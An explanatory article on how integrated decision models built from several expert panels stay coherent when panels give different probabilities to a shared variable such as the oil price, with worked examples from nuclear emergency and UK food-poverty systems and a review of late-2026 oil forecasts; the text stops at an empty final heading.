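# When expert panels disagree about a shared uncertain variable: keeping an integrated model coherent

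## Expert panels, integrated models and shared variables

An integrating decision support system (integrating system for short) is a computer tool that links the models of several expert panels and scores policies from their combined outputs. Each panel is responsible for one part of the overall model. Governments want such tools for decisions that no single field covers. Whether to evacuate a town after a reactor accident, for example, depends on engineering, weather, biology, medicine and public money. An uncertain quantity that enters the models of two or more panels, such as next year's oil price, is called a shared variable. Panels sometimes give a shared variable different probabilities, which can make the policy scores unreliable even when every panel has done its own work well.

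### Why the work is split between panels

Leonelli and Smith, in *Using Graphical Models and Multi-attribute Utility Theory for Probabilistic Uncertainty Handling*, sketch a nuclear emergency as ten linked modules under six panels. Engineers cover the power plant and the release of radioactive material. An environment panel covers how the material spreads through air and water and settles on the ground. Biologists estimate how much of it animals and people absorb, doctors estimate the harm to health, and two more panels handle political effects and costs. Because some modules use the outputs of others, the environment panel cannot forecast contamination without the engineers' estimate of the release, and the doctors cannot estimate harm without the biologists' estimate of exposure.

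Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015), in *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, advise against having one team build a single model of all this, except when the system is fairly small. The model would contain hundreds of thousands of uncertain quantities, and no single body could realistically vouch for every probability in it. It would also become outdated as the panels revised their parts in response to new data and science. Finally, a government has to defend its choice to auditors and the public, and if someone challenges a forecast of crop yields, the crop experts are the people who can reply.

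So the panels keep their own models, which may be very detailed, and pass on only the summaries that the final scores need. Smith, Barons and Leonelli, in *Decision focused inference on networked probabilistic systems*, give a toy case with two panels. A nutrition panel forecasts an index X of malnutrition among 11-year-olds. An education panel forecasts their test results Y with the equation Y = θX + ε, where θ is the uncertain strength of the effect and ε is random error that averages zero. The nutrition panel hands over the mean and the variance of X (the variance measures how widely the possible values spread around the mean). The education panel hands over the mean and variance of θ and the variance of ε. If the two panels' uncertainties are independent, the rest is arithmetic, with E standing for the probability-weighted average:

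E(Y) = E(θ) × E(X)

E(Y²) = E(θ²) × E(X²) + variance of ε

The average of each square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the panels have already supplied everything on the right-hand side. The education panel only has to work out what follows from each level of malnutrition, without forecasting malnutrition itself.

### From RODOS to the UK food system

After the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, European governments responded to the fallout in different and often conflicting ways, which confused the public. They then commissioned a common system for nuclear emergencies, RODOS (Real-time On-line Decision Support). According to *JRODOS*, a page by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which coordinated the work, development began around 1990, and about 40 institutions from almost 20 countries took part during the European research programme that ended in 1999. The system is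 still in use. KIT's *Calculating for Cases of Emergency* describes researchers using it to advise the Ukrainian authorities on what would happen if one of the country's nuclear plants were damaged.

RODOS had three parts. The first analysed incoming data and forecast the contamination, the second simulated countermeasures, and the third ranked them. A few of the modules inside were statistical, others used fuzzy logic (reasoning with degrees of truth), and many were deterministic, producing one answer with no measure of uncertainty. Smith and colleagues, one of whom helped to develop the system, report that the modules ended up passing one another a single list of means, in effect ignoring the uncertainty around those means.

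That shortcut can reverse a decision. In an invented example, Leonelli and Smith compare evacuation with protective measures such as sheltering. They measure harm as the number of people with symptoms multiplied by the financial cost, so lower is better. The cost rises with the number of people, so harm depends partly on the square of that number. Evacuation has the lower mean number of people affected (2 against 2.5, in arbitrary units) but a much larger variance (8 against 3). Using means alone, evacuation scores 13 and protective measures 17.5, so evacuation looks better. Including the variances changes the scores to 29 and 23.5, so protective measures look better. The ranking changes because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, which the means-only calculation omits.

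The second large application was household food poverty in the UK, where the same statisticians worked with Warwickshire County Council. Smith and colleagues identified a problem with shared variables here, because the cost of oil and the weather both affect how much food farms produce, how it travels and whether households can get it. Different panels forecast these effects, and their views of oil and weather may conflict. Smith and colleagues asked how a system with such contradictions could ever be coherent and justifiable. In *Where the Bee Sucks*, a later application to pollinator policy, Barons and Shenvi (2022) say more bluntly that if two panels each rely on a distribution for the future oil price, they must use the same one.

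In *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020) built a proof of concept for the food system, using yearly public data from 2008 to 2018. They divided its 16 nodes among nine panels.

| Panel | Takes inputs from |
|---|---|
| Household income | Employment, tax and benefits; cost of living |
| Food costs | Food supply; oil and energy |
| Employment, tax and benefits | Demography; economy |
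| Cost of living | Food costs; oil and energy; economy |
| Food supply | Weather; economy |
| Oil and energy | Economy |
| Demography | None |
| Weather | None |
| Economy | None |

In the equations fitted for the demonstration, which leave out the weather link, a single assumption about the oil price affects the final score by several routes. The oil price sets the cost of energy, which enters the equations for food and housing costs. Both of these feed the cost of living, which enters the equation for household income. Income and food costs together drive the two outcomes that the system scores: hospital admissions with malnutrition, and the share of pupils whom the education ministry classes as disadvantaged. Social unrest was meant to be a third outcome, but there were no data for it.

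In this design, one panel forecasts oil for everybody. A council that only gathered existing forecasts would have no guarantee of a single shared forecast. Barons and colleagues note that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the Treasury and the Confederation of British Industry all publish forecasts of the UK economy. This problem is likely to recur, since statisticians have applied the method in other fields, including counter-terrorism and the preservation of digital records. *Propagating moments in probabilistic graphical models with polynomial regression forms* (2023) includes a simplified version of a tool developed with a UK county council to compare the running costs and emissions of heating technologies, again with several panels.

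### Two panels and one oil price

In an invented example, a council is deciding whether to set up a hardship fund for next year. The oil price will be either high or low. The food-production panel gives a high price a probability of 0.2, and the household-costs panel gives it 0.6.

Each panel uses the oil price to forecast another variable. The food-production panel, for example, puts the probability that food will be expensive at 0.8 if the oil price is high and 0.3 if it is low. These figures belong to a conditional distribution, which is the distribution of one variable given the value of another. Multiplying this distribution by the panel's probabilities for the oil price produces a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of oil and food prices.

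| Food-production panel | Food dear | Food cheap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil high | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Oil low | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The totals at the edges are the marginal distributions of each variable. This panel's probability that food will be expensive is 0.40 across all oil outcomes. Anyone with the whole table can calculate the conditional probabilities (for example, 0.16 divided by 0.20 is 0.8), but the totals alone are not enough.

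The household-costs panel puts the probability of steep heating bills at 0.9 if oil prices are high and 0.4 if they are low. It puts the probability of high oil prices at 0.6, so its overall probability of steep bills is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70.

A Bayesian network is the usual way to join such pieces. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows that never form a loop, together with a conditional distribution for each node given the nodes that point to it. The joint distribution is the product of all of these. Here one arrow runs from oil to food and another from oil to bills:

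P(oil, food, bills) = P(oil) × P(food given oil) × P(bills given oil)

The missing arrow between food and bills represents the assumption that someone who already knows the oil price learns nothing more about heating bills from the price of food. In an integrating system, a node can represent a panel's entire model. Before anyone supplies numbers, the panels agree on the arrows, the policies to compare and the outcomes that matter. The formula has one place for P(oil), but two panels have supplied different numbers for it, and these agreements don't resolve the difference.

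The choice depends on utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. Barons and Shenvi describe scores that usually run from 0 to 100. Suppose the council rates next year without the fund at 90 if oil is low and 40 if oil is high, and rates it with the fund at 75 either way. A policy's expected utility is the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the best policy has the highest expected utility. If the probability of high oil is 0.2, as the food-production panel judges, going without the fund scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80, which beats 75. If it is 0.6, as the household-costs panel judges, going without the fund scores only 60, so the council should set up the fund. The ranking changes at a probability of 0.3, which lies between the two panels' values.

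The council here is the decision centre, which uses the integrating system and chooses the policy. It is usually a team, and Barons, Wright and Smith's *Eliciting Probabilistic Judgements for Integrating Decision Support Systems* requires that its members largely want to work together towards a common goal. A centre that works like a court, with advocates for and against each policy, could at best use the system to support one side.

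Nobody in the centre believes everything in the model, so the theory imagines a single reasoner who does, called the supra-Bayesian. This reasoner is "Bayesian" because it holds probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability. In a nuclear emergency, the supra-Bayesian would hold the engineers' beliefs about the reactor and the doctors' beliefs about radiation sickness, and would compute expected utilities from both. This works well as long as each belief has one source, but the council's supra-Bayesian has two sources for its belief about next year's oil price.

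### Open and hidden disagreement

If both panels report a distribution for the oil price, the centre can see that they disagree, because it has the two figures, 0.2 and 0.6.

The panels' disagreement about oil is hidden if they report only their final forecasts. The food-production panel reports a 0.40 probability of dear food, and the household-costs panel reports a 0.70 probability of steep bills. These forecasts concern different things and neither mentions oil, so even a careful reader could miss the conflict. Yet each panel has already averaged over its own probabilities for the oil price, and its forecast doesn't show what they were. If the food-production panel had used a 0.6 probability of high oil prices, it would have reported 0.60 for dear food instead of 0.40.

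The council presumably cares most about households that face expensive food and high heating bills in the same year, but the two reports alone only narrow the probability of both to between 0.10 and 0.40. Multiplying the reports' separate probabilities gives 0.28, but that treats food prices and heating bills as unrelated when oil drives both. Calculating the probability through the network, which accounts for this link, gives 0.24 with the food-production panel's oil price and 0.48 with the household-costs panel's.

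Smith and colleagues describe the same loss of information in a two-panel example about food safety. One panel judges whether a foodstuff has become poisonous. The other judges whether quality controls would catch the contamination before the food reaches the public, and it should report two probabilities, one for poisonous food and one for safe food. If it reports only a single overall figure, the centre cannot recover the joint distribution and so cannot in general score its policies. They conclude that combining panels' outputs may be formally impossible if nobody has settled the structure beforehand.

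Hidden disagreement probably arises more easily than open disagreement, because panels usually build their models for their own purposes before anyone thinks of linking them. Barons and colleagues give the example of flooding, which can disrupt both food production and distribution. If separate components forecast the two, each may contain its own assumption about floods, which the other panel has no reason to check. The wording of a request can affect whether such an assumption is noticed. A council that asks the food-production panel how likely high food prices are will get 0.40. If it asks how likely they are at each oil price, it will get 0.8 and 0.3, and will notice at once that it still needs probabilities for the oil prices.

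## Why the whole model needs one distribution for a shared variable

The argument that two panels must use the same oil-price distribution has five premises. A centre that rejects one of them may not have to accept the conclusion.

1. The decision centre wants to act as a single agent would.
2. It ranks policies by expected utility.
3. It computes all its expected utilities from one joint distribution.
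4. A joint distribution gives each variable exactly one marginal distribution.
5. The panels mean the same quantity when they talk about "the oil price".

If all five hold, the centre's scores depend on a single probability of high oil prices. That probability cannot be both the food-production panel's 0.2 and the household-costs panel's 0.6. Any panel forecast based on a different figure is inconsistent with the scores.

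Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, turn the premises about the centre into specific conditions. Its members must collaborate and agree on the policies, the network's arrows and the general form of the utility function. They must also agree who is expert about what, and adopt the designated panel's beliefs on each part of the problem as their own, an arrangement called delegation. The integrating system is "adequate" if the panels' beliefs then determine the expected utility of every policy unambiguously. The council's system is not adequate, because going without the hardship fund scores 80 with one panel's oil figure and 60 with the other's. Delegation doesn't prevent this when two panels each consider oil part of their own subject.

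### When two panels' tables fit together

Let x be the oil price, y the food price and z the heating bill. The food-production panel supplies a table p₁(x, y) and the household-costs panel supplies a table p₂(x, z). A joint distribution p(x, y, z) that is consistent with both tables exists exactly when the panels give the oil price the same marginal distribution, p₁(x) = p₂(x).

If such a joint distribution exists, adding it up over z gives p₁(x, y), and adding that up over y gives p₁(x). Adding it up over y first gives p₂(x, z), and adding that up over z gives p₂(x). Both calculations add the same numbers in a different order, so p₁(x) must equal p₂(x). The council's panels have 0.2 and 0.6 for the same probability, so no joint distribution contains both of their tables, whatever an analyst assumes about the link between food and bills.

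To see that agreement is sufficient, call the shared marginal p(x) and define

p(x, y, z) = p₁(x, y) × p₂(x, z) / p(x)

with zero wherever p(x) is zero. No entry is negative. Adding up over z turns p₂(x, z) into p(x), which cancels the denominator and leaves p₁(x, y). Adding up over y leaves p₂(x, z) in the same way.

Suppose the household-costs panel adopts the food-production panel's probability of 0.2 for high oil prices. Its probability of high oil prices and steep bills becomes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The food-production panel's probability of high oil prices and expensive food is 0.16, so the first entry in the combined table is 0.16 × 0.18 / 0.20 = 0.144.

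| | Dear food, steep bills | Dear food, modest bills | Cheap food, steep bills | Cheap food, modest bills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil high | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.200 |
| Oil low | 0.096 | 0.144 | 0.224 | 0.336 | 0.800 |
| Total | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.260 | 0.340 | 1.000 |

Statisticians call this formula a Markov combination. It multiplies the common distribution of x by each model's conditional distribution given x. Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2018) credit it to Dawid and Lauritzen in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, and state it for any number of models that share x, including models of continuous quantities.

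If the panels agree about oil, at least one joint distribution fits both their tables, but there are usually many. In a high-oil year the panels give dear food a probability of 0.8 and steep bills 0.9, so the probability of both lies between 0.7 and 0.8. In a low-oil year it lies between 0 and 0.3. Averaged over oil prices, the council's probability of both could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40 without changing either panel's table. The Markov combination gives 0.24 because it treats food and bills as independent once the oil price is known. Goudie and colleagues note that it has the highest entropy of all the joint distributions that preserve the tables, which roughly means that it adds the least information beyond them. That makes it a reasonable default. But natural gas goes into both fertiliser and home heating, so 0.24 would be too low if a gas shortage could push up food prices and bills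 together even at a fixed oil price.

Models can have mismatched marginals for a shared quantity even when nobody has stated a view about it. Goudie and colleagues discuss two models of the A/H1N1 influenza pandemic that share a lower bound on the number of patients admitted to intensive care with the virus. One derives the bound from weekly counts of suspected cases. The other combines wider evidence on severity, which implies a different distribution for the bound. An earlier team had passed an approximate result from one model to the other, which left their joint model unclear. Goudie and colleagues give both models a common distribution for the bound, a step they call marginal replacement, before combining them.

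### Agreement in a circle can still fail

With three or more panels, agreement on every shared variable may not guarantee that a joint distribution exists. Suppose one panel covers variables A and B, another covers B and C, and a third covers C and A. Each panel judges its variables equally likely to be high or low, so no two panels disagree about the variable they share. But each panel also reports that its two variables always differ. If A is high, B must be low, so C must be high, so A must be low. No combination of values satisfies all three panels, so no joint distribution can match all three reports.

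Less extreme reports can also be inconsistent. Whatever values A, B and C take, either two of the three pairs differ or none do. The average number of differing pairs is therefore at most 2. This average equals the sum of the three pairs' probabilities of differing, so that sum can't exceed 2 either. If each panel puts its pair's probability at 0.7, the total is 2.1, and no single joint distribution can match all three tables, even though each table looks unremarkable on its own.

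In 1962 the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev worked out which patterns of overlap are safe. An equivalent version of his condition is easy to check by hand:

- List the variables in each panel's table.
- Cross out any variable that appears in only one list.
- Delete any list that is contained in another.
- Repeat until nothing more can go.

If everything is removed, tables that agree wherever they overlap always fit into a joint distribution. If anything remains, some tables that agree on every overlap don't fit. The council's lists are {oil, food} and {oil, bills}. Food and bills each appear only once, so they are removed, leaving two identical lists that contain only oil, which are then removed too. With {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}, there is nothing to remove.

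Panels that share two variables must also agree on the joint distribution of those variables. Suppose two panels both use oil prices and winter weather. They may agree about each variable alone, but if one panel treats them as unrelated and the other expects cold winters to bring high oil prices, no single joint distribution can match both panels' probabilities.

The UK food system that Barons and colleagues designed contains circles. The food-supply panel's variables include food supply and the economy, the food-costs panel's include food supply, food costs and oil, and the cost-of-living panel's include food costs, oil and the economy. These three lists remain after the crossing-out. If every panel provided a full table covering its own variable and its inputs, checking that each pair of tables agreed where they overlapped would not prove that all the tables fit together.

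This design avoids the problem because each panel supplies only a conditional distribution for its own variable given its inputs, and in a network without loops the product of these is always a joint distribution. When a council assembles ready-made reports instead, there is no guarantee that they fit a single joint distribution.

### Centres that do not act as one agent

A centre that works like a court rejects the first premise. Each side needs to use a single oil-price distribution throughout its own case, because an opponent could otherwise point out the contradiction. The two sides don't need to use the same distribution.

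Members who differ only in what they want still have good reason to use the same forecasts, because otherwise they can't tell whether they are arguing about the facts or about their priorities. Smith and colleagues reproduce a sample output from RODOS, the European nuclear emergency system, that compares strategies for relocating people after an accident. The most extensive strategy relocates 706,000 people, costs 28 billion roubles and averts an estimated 3,200 fatal cancers. The most limited relocates 3,000, protects another 703,000 by other means, costs 14 billion roubles and averts an estimated 380. Two officials could accept all of these figures and still prefer different strategies.

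Acting as one agent is more contentious when members differ in both beliefs and values. Suppose one member puts the probability of high oil prices at 0.9, and would gain 10 units of utility from a contract if prices are high and lose 10 if they are low. Another puts the probability at 0.1 and has the opposite gains and losses, so each expects to gain 8. If the contract also lowers each member's utility by 1 whether prices are high or low, both still want it. But a single agent that averages their utilities values the contract at −1 whatever probability it uses, because their other gains and losses cancel out.

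The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, since the two members want the same contract for incompatible reasons. Arguably the single agent is right to ignore it, but a centre that acts as one agent may reject something every member wants, so its members should choose deliberately to act as one. Leonelli and colleagues' conditions rule this case out because everyone adopts the designated panel's beliefs and agrees on the form of the utility function. They report that the food-poverty and nuclear applications broadly met the requirement to collaborate. That is the developers' own judgement, but it seems plausible for a county council or an emergency authority, which has to settle on one policy and defend it.

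### Sets of probabilities instead of one

Calculating expected utility requires a precise probability even when there is little evidence. Supporters of imprecise probabilities, such as the statistician Peter Walley, think a reasoner should then use a set of distributions. The council might say only that the probability of high oil prices is between 0.2 and 0.6.

Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment of 1961 is the best-known argument against requiring a single distribution. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution can explain both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. Defenders of expected utility call this pattern a mistake. Their opponents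 answer that it is sensible to treat a known chance of one third differently from an unknown chance.

A set of distributions may fail to rank the policies. As the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the score without the hardship fund falls from 80 to 60, while the score with it stays at 75. A system that can't rank the policies isn't adequate in Leonelli and colleagues' sense. But if the experts don't know more than that, leaving the policies unranked may describe the situation better than a precise ranking, and there are decision rules for choosing with several distributions.

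Even then, the panels still have to share something. Every distribution in the set is a joint distribution over all the variables, so each candidate probability for oil has to run through both panels' models at once. Write q for the probability of high oil prices. The panels' conditional figures then give:

P(dear food) = 0.3 + 0.5q

P(steep bills) = 0.4 + 0.5q

The probability of steep bills is therefore 0.1 higher than that of dear food, whatever q is. Suppose an analyst instead lets each panel's range vary separately, with dear food between 0.40 and 0.60 and steep bills between 0.50 and 0.70. The difference then appears to range from −0.10 to 0.30, so it's unclear even which is more likely. The panels' original reports, 0.40 and 0.70, give a difference of 0.30, three times its value under any shared q. So if the case for imprecise probabilities is accepted, the model can use a set of distributions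 instead of a single one, but all its parts must share that set and use the same distribution from it at the same time.

The centre can compute its scores from separate marginals, without a joint distribution, if the utility function is a sum of terms that each depend on only one panel's outcomes. Even then, incoherent probabilities can expose the centre to a sure loss.

### Whether the panels mean the same quantity

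The council's panels might not disagree. Neither has said what counts as a "high" oil price. Suppose both give a probability of 0.4 to prices below $80 a barrel, 0.4 to prices from $80 to $120, and 0.2 to prices above $120. If the food-production panel counts prices above $120 as high and the household-costs panel counts prices above $80, they will report 0.2 and 0.6. Replacing both figures with a compromise of 0.4 would introduce an error into two correct models. The panels should instead agree on a threshold and restate the conditional probabilities that depended on their old thresholds.

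Decision analysts use the clarity test to catch such cases. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the field, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but exercises no judgement. A quantity passes the test if the clairvoyant could state its value without asking what the question means. "Will oil be expensive next year?" fails. "Will the daily spot prices for Brent crude published by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) average more than $90 a barrel over calendar year 2027, without adjusting for inflation?" passes. (Brent is the North Sea benchmark, and the spot price is the price for prompt delivery.)

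If the panels leave any detail in the longer question unspecified, they can appear to disagree when they don't. A household-costs panel probably thinks in pounds, and $90 is £72 when a pound buys $1.25 but about £64 when it buys $1.40. With inflation at 3%, $90 in 2027 is worth about $87 in 2026 money.

The test defines the quantity precisely, but it doesn't specify the information and assumptions behind a probability. Panels need to state those separately, for instance by recording the date of their latest data and any policy they assume.

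### Official oil forecasts in late 2026

War in the Middle East restricted oil shipments in 2026, and three forecasts published that October differed on the average oil price for 2027. The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) gives $79 a barrel, the October edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) gives $84, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives $87.39. A council whose panels had each picked a different forecast would seem to have a three-way disagreement.

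When a panel looked up its forecast could matter more than which institution it chose. In July the EIA expected Brent to average $65 in 2027, as the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *EIA大幅下调油价预期，预计美国今明两年用电需求创新高* (2026). The United States and Iran had just agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the main shipping route out of the Gulf. The EIA raised its forecast to $74 in September and to $84 in October, after attacks on a Saudi pipeline. By November it was $85.78, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *EIA：2026年WTI均价预计88.29美元/桶 此前预测88.21美元/桶* (2026). The EIA's forecast thus moved by about $21 in four months, while the three institutions' forecasts were about $8 apart in October.

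| Forecast | Figures from | Price measured | 2026 average | 2027 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA, July | 财联社 | Brent | – | $65 |
| EIA, September | EIA | Brent | $91 | $74 |
| EIA, October | EIA | Brent | $96 | $84 |
| IMF, October | IMF | Average of three crudes | $95.74 | $87.39 |
| World Bank, October | World Bank | Brent | $91 | $79 |
| EIA, November | 每日经济新闻 | Brent | $97.44 | $85.78 |
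| EIA, November | 每日经济新闻 | WTI | $88.29 | $80.54 |

Projections can also use information that is older than their publication date suggests. The EIA fixed its October inputs on the first of the month, five days before publication. The European Central Bank's September projections used a cut-off of 19 August, as board member Lane (2026) noted in *Outlook for the euro area economy*.

The World Bank's $91 for 2026 may be based on old data. The Bank published it on 28 October, when most of the year's prices were already known. The EIA's October figures, which include a forecast of $105 for the last quarter, imply an average of about $93 for January to September. For the year to average $91, the last quarter would then have to average about $85. But Brent averaged $124 in October, according to EIA figures in Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*.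 November and December would have had to average roughly $65, and nothing in the Bank's account suggests such a fall. More likely, the Bank fixed its inputs weeks earlier or used a different price series. The EIA's September forecast for 2026 was also $91.

The choice of benchmark creates another gap. In the EIA's November forecast, the American benchmark WTI (West Texas Intermediate) is $5.24 cheaper than Brent in 2027. Two panels that both trusted the EIA could differ by that much because one used WTI and the other used Brent.

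Adjusting for the benchmark doesn't always bring forecasts closer together. The IMF's price is a simple average of Brent, WTI and Dubai Fateh, as IANS reported in *IMF sees oil at $95.74 in 2026* (2026). If Dubai crude costs the same as Brent and the EIA's gap for WTI is right, that average is about $1.75 below Brent. The IMF's $87.39 would then correspond to roughly $89 for Brent, which is further from the EIA's forecast than the unadjusted figure. This conversion is only rough, because disruption in the Gulf could easily move Dubai prices away from Brent.

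The IMF also takes its price from futures markets, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery. Even specialists can't easily infer an expected price from a futures price. Chinn (2026), in *Front Month Brent Futures near 2022 Peak Level*, explains that a rise in futures prices may reflect a higher expected price or a higher risk premium, the extra that buyers pay for protection. He cites Robin Brooks, who attributed most of the autumn increase to a risk premium, perhaps an excessive one, ahead of an expected return to open war. Chinn found this reasoning reasonable but thought that markets might understandably put more weight on larger disruptions after several big surprises.

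Probabilities implied by market prices have the same problem. Suppose every trader puts the probability of high oil prices at 0.2, but values a pound twice as much in a high-oil year. Market prices then imply a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 0.33. The council should set up the hardship fund if the probability exceeds 0.3. A panel that treated the market's 0.33 as a forecast would recommend the fund, although every trader's own probability is 0.2, which is below the threshold. It would also count the hardship of a high-oil year twice, since the council's utilities already include it.

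Even "Brent" can mean either a futures price or a spot price. The nearest futures contract rose $14.11 in October to end the month at $117.64, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 13.63% This Month* (2026). The spot price averaged $124 that month.

Forecasts may also depend on different assumptions. The World Bank's $79 forecast assumes that the conflicts affecting commodity supplies don't intensify in a major way. If several risks materialise together, the Bank thinks Brent could average $105 in 2027. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and the Bank gives the worse one a probability of 0.26. Its overall average would then be about $85.76, within two cents of the EIA's November figure. The Bank doesn't give such a probability, so we can't tell from the headline numbers alone whether the two institutions disagree. The headline numbers also aren't distributions,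 and forecasters with the same average could hold very different views about the chance of $120 oil.

One difference remains after these checks. The Dutch bank Rabobank expected Brent to average $120 in the first half of 2027 and then fall to $92, as EconoTimes reported in *Rabobank Sees Brent Averaging $120 in First Half of 2027* (2026). The EIA's Brent forecast, published within a week of Rabobank's, is $85.78 for the whole year. If Rabobank is right about the first half, the second half would have to average about $52 to produce the EIA's figure.

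The forecasts most likely differ because the two forecasters disagree about how quickly Gulf oil will return to the market. In October the EIA expected lost production to fall from about 4.5 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026 to 2.7 million in the first quarter of 2027. If that disagreement explains the difference, two panels using these forecasts might agree on the oil price for any given level of Gulf supply. Gulf supply would then be the variable that needs a common distribution.

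## What incoherence costs

Suppose the council considers a scheme that moves a fixed supply of subsidised fuel from farms to homes. If the oil price is high, the scheme raises food costs by £10 million and cuts household costs by £9 million. If the oil price is low, it raises food costs by £1 million and leaves household costs unchanged. Either way, the county ends up £1 million worse off.

But if each module of the integrating system uses its own panel's probability of high oil prices, the scheme appears to save £2.6 million.

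| Change in costs (£ million) | Oil high | Oil low | Probability of high oil used | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +10 | +1 | 0.2 | +2.8 |
| Households | −9 | 0 | 0.6 | −5.4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | – | −2.6 |

The system uses a low probability of high oil prices to calculate the harm and a high probability to calculate the benefit, even though the arithmetic in each module is correct.

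If both modules used the same probability q, the food module would output 1 + 9q and the household module −9q, and the total would be 1 for any q. With different probabilities, the total is 1 + 9 × (food panel's probability − household panel's probability). The error is the gap between the panels multiplied by the amount that should have cancelled out, here 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. A gap of just over 0.11 would make the scheme look worthwhile.

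### When adding up separate scores is safe

The council still needs a common distribution when its utility function is a sum, even though the centre can then add up the panels' separate expected values. In the fuel scheme, the costs are a simple sum, and the system still recommends a guaranteed loss.

The problem also arises when every effect goes in the same direction. Suppose two policies each add £10 million to costs if oil is high and nothing if it is low. Under policy A, £9 million of this falls on food and £1 million on households, and under policy B the split is reversed. The system calculates an expected cost, in £ million, of 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.4 for A and 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.6 for B, although their total costs are identical. If A also carried a fixed fee of £3 million, its expected cost would rise to 5.4 and the system would still rank it ahead of B, even though A would cost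 £3 million more at every oil price.

Disagreement can't distort the ranking if only one module's score varies with the policy. If every policy affects food costs alone, the household module adds the same amount to each policy's score. A coherent system that used the food-production panel's 0.2 throughout would then produce the same ranking. The same is true if a policy changes household costs by a fixed amount at every oil price, because the average of a constant doesn't depend on the probabilities. The total scores may still be wrong, which matters if the council compares them with a budget.

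A council that compares three policies may never encounter a case like the fuel scheme. The risk is probably greater for a system that searches thousands of combinations for the best score, because it will tend to select policies whose scores are inflated by the disagreement.

### Shared distributions and shared draws

Agreeing on a distribution prevents the sure loss, but the system can still misstate risk. Many panels use simulations. In each of thousands of trials, the computer draws an oil price at random from the distribution and works out the consequences.

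Suppose food costs and household costs both move fully with the oil price, and each has a standard deviation of £10 million. If both models use the same oil price draws, a high price in a trial raises both costs, and the total has a standard deviation of £20 million. If each model makes its own draws from the same distribution, a high price in one model often coincides with a low price in the other. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add up to 100 + 100 = 200, so the total appears to have a standard deviation of only √200, or about £14.1 million.

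A council that relied on the lower figure would save too little. If the total follows a bell curve, the council would need a reserve of about £33 million to cover overruns in 95% of years. If it used separate draws, it would set aside about £23 million, which would run out in roughly 12% of years instead of 5%.

Separate draws can also make the model show risk that doesn't exist. The fuel scheme always costs £1 million, but with separate draws some trials combine expensive oil in the food model with cheap oil in the household model, and the scheme seems to cost £10 million. Other trials do the reverse, and it seems to save £8 million. The average cost is still correct at £1 million, so checking averages wouldn't reveal the error.

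The models therefore need to use the same list of draws in the same order. Savage and Thibault (2015) describe a file format for such lists in *Towards a Simulation Network or the Medium Is the Monte Carlo*. They mention a petroleum firm whose ventures all used one list of oil prices, so if oil cost $60 on trial 437 in one venture's simulation, it cost $60 on trial 437 in all of them. The firm could then add up the ventures' results trial by trial.

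Their second example is a coastal region that faces storm surges. Each municipality estimates the damage it would suffer at each flood level, which it can do without forecasting floods. A central body sends every municipality the same list of simulated surges, and the resulting damages add up to a distribution for the whole region. The council's panels could work the same way, using a single list of oil prices.

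### The betting argument

A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is known as a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based an argument for the rules of probability on such bets, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, present as a game. A bookie states a fair price p for each uncertain quantity X. A gambler then picks a number α, and the bookie receives

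α × (X − p)

The bookie buys X at the price p if α is positive and sells it at that price if α is negative. The gambler receives the opposite amount. The bookie's prices are incoherent if the gambler can pick a finite set of bets that together cost the bookie money in every case. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are the expected values under some probability distribution.

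Let X be 1 if the oil price is high and 0 if it is low. The council's system prices X at 0.2 in one module and 0.6 in the other. A gambler can buy X at the first price (α = −1) and sell it at the second (α = 1), and the system receives

−(X − 0.2) + (X − 0.6) = −0.4

at either oil price. The fuel scheme amounts to nine such pairs. They cancel out, but the system values them at 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, so it would accept a cost of 1 to get them.

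The council's incoherence can cause losses even though nobody is betting against it, because the fuel scheme only has to be on the list of policies. The objection that a real bookie who kept losing would stop trading therefore doesn't apply.

Another objection concerns the Package Principle, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) sets out as a premise. Under this principle, someone who ought to pay one price for a first bet and another price for a second ought to pay the sum for both. Critics question this because a person who would pay £500 for either of two gambles may be unable to afford both. The objection has little force when an integrating system adds up its modules' scores, because such a system already follows the principle. It has more force if the utility function isn't a sum.

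Schervish and colleagues discuss the requirement that the bookie trade in both directions at a single price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith relaxed this requirement by letting the bookie state a lower price for buying and a higher price for selling. Such prices are coherent, roughly, if they are the lowest and highest expected values in a set of distributions. If the council as a whole would buy X at 0.2 or less and sell it at 0.6 or more, no gambler could guarantee a profit. The same two figures cause a sure loss only when each module uses its own figure instead of a shared set with both figures as its limits.

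### The accuracy argument

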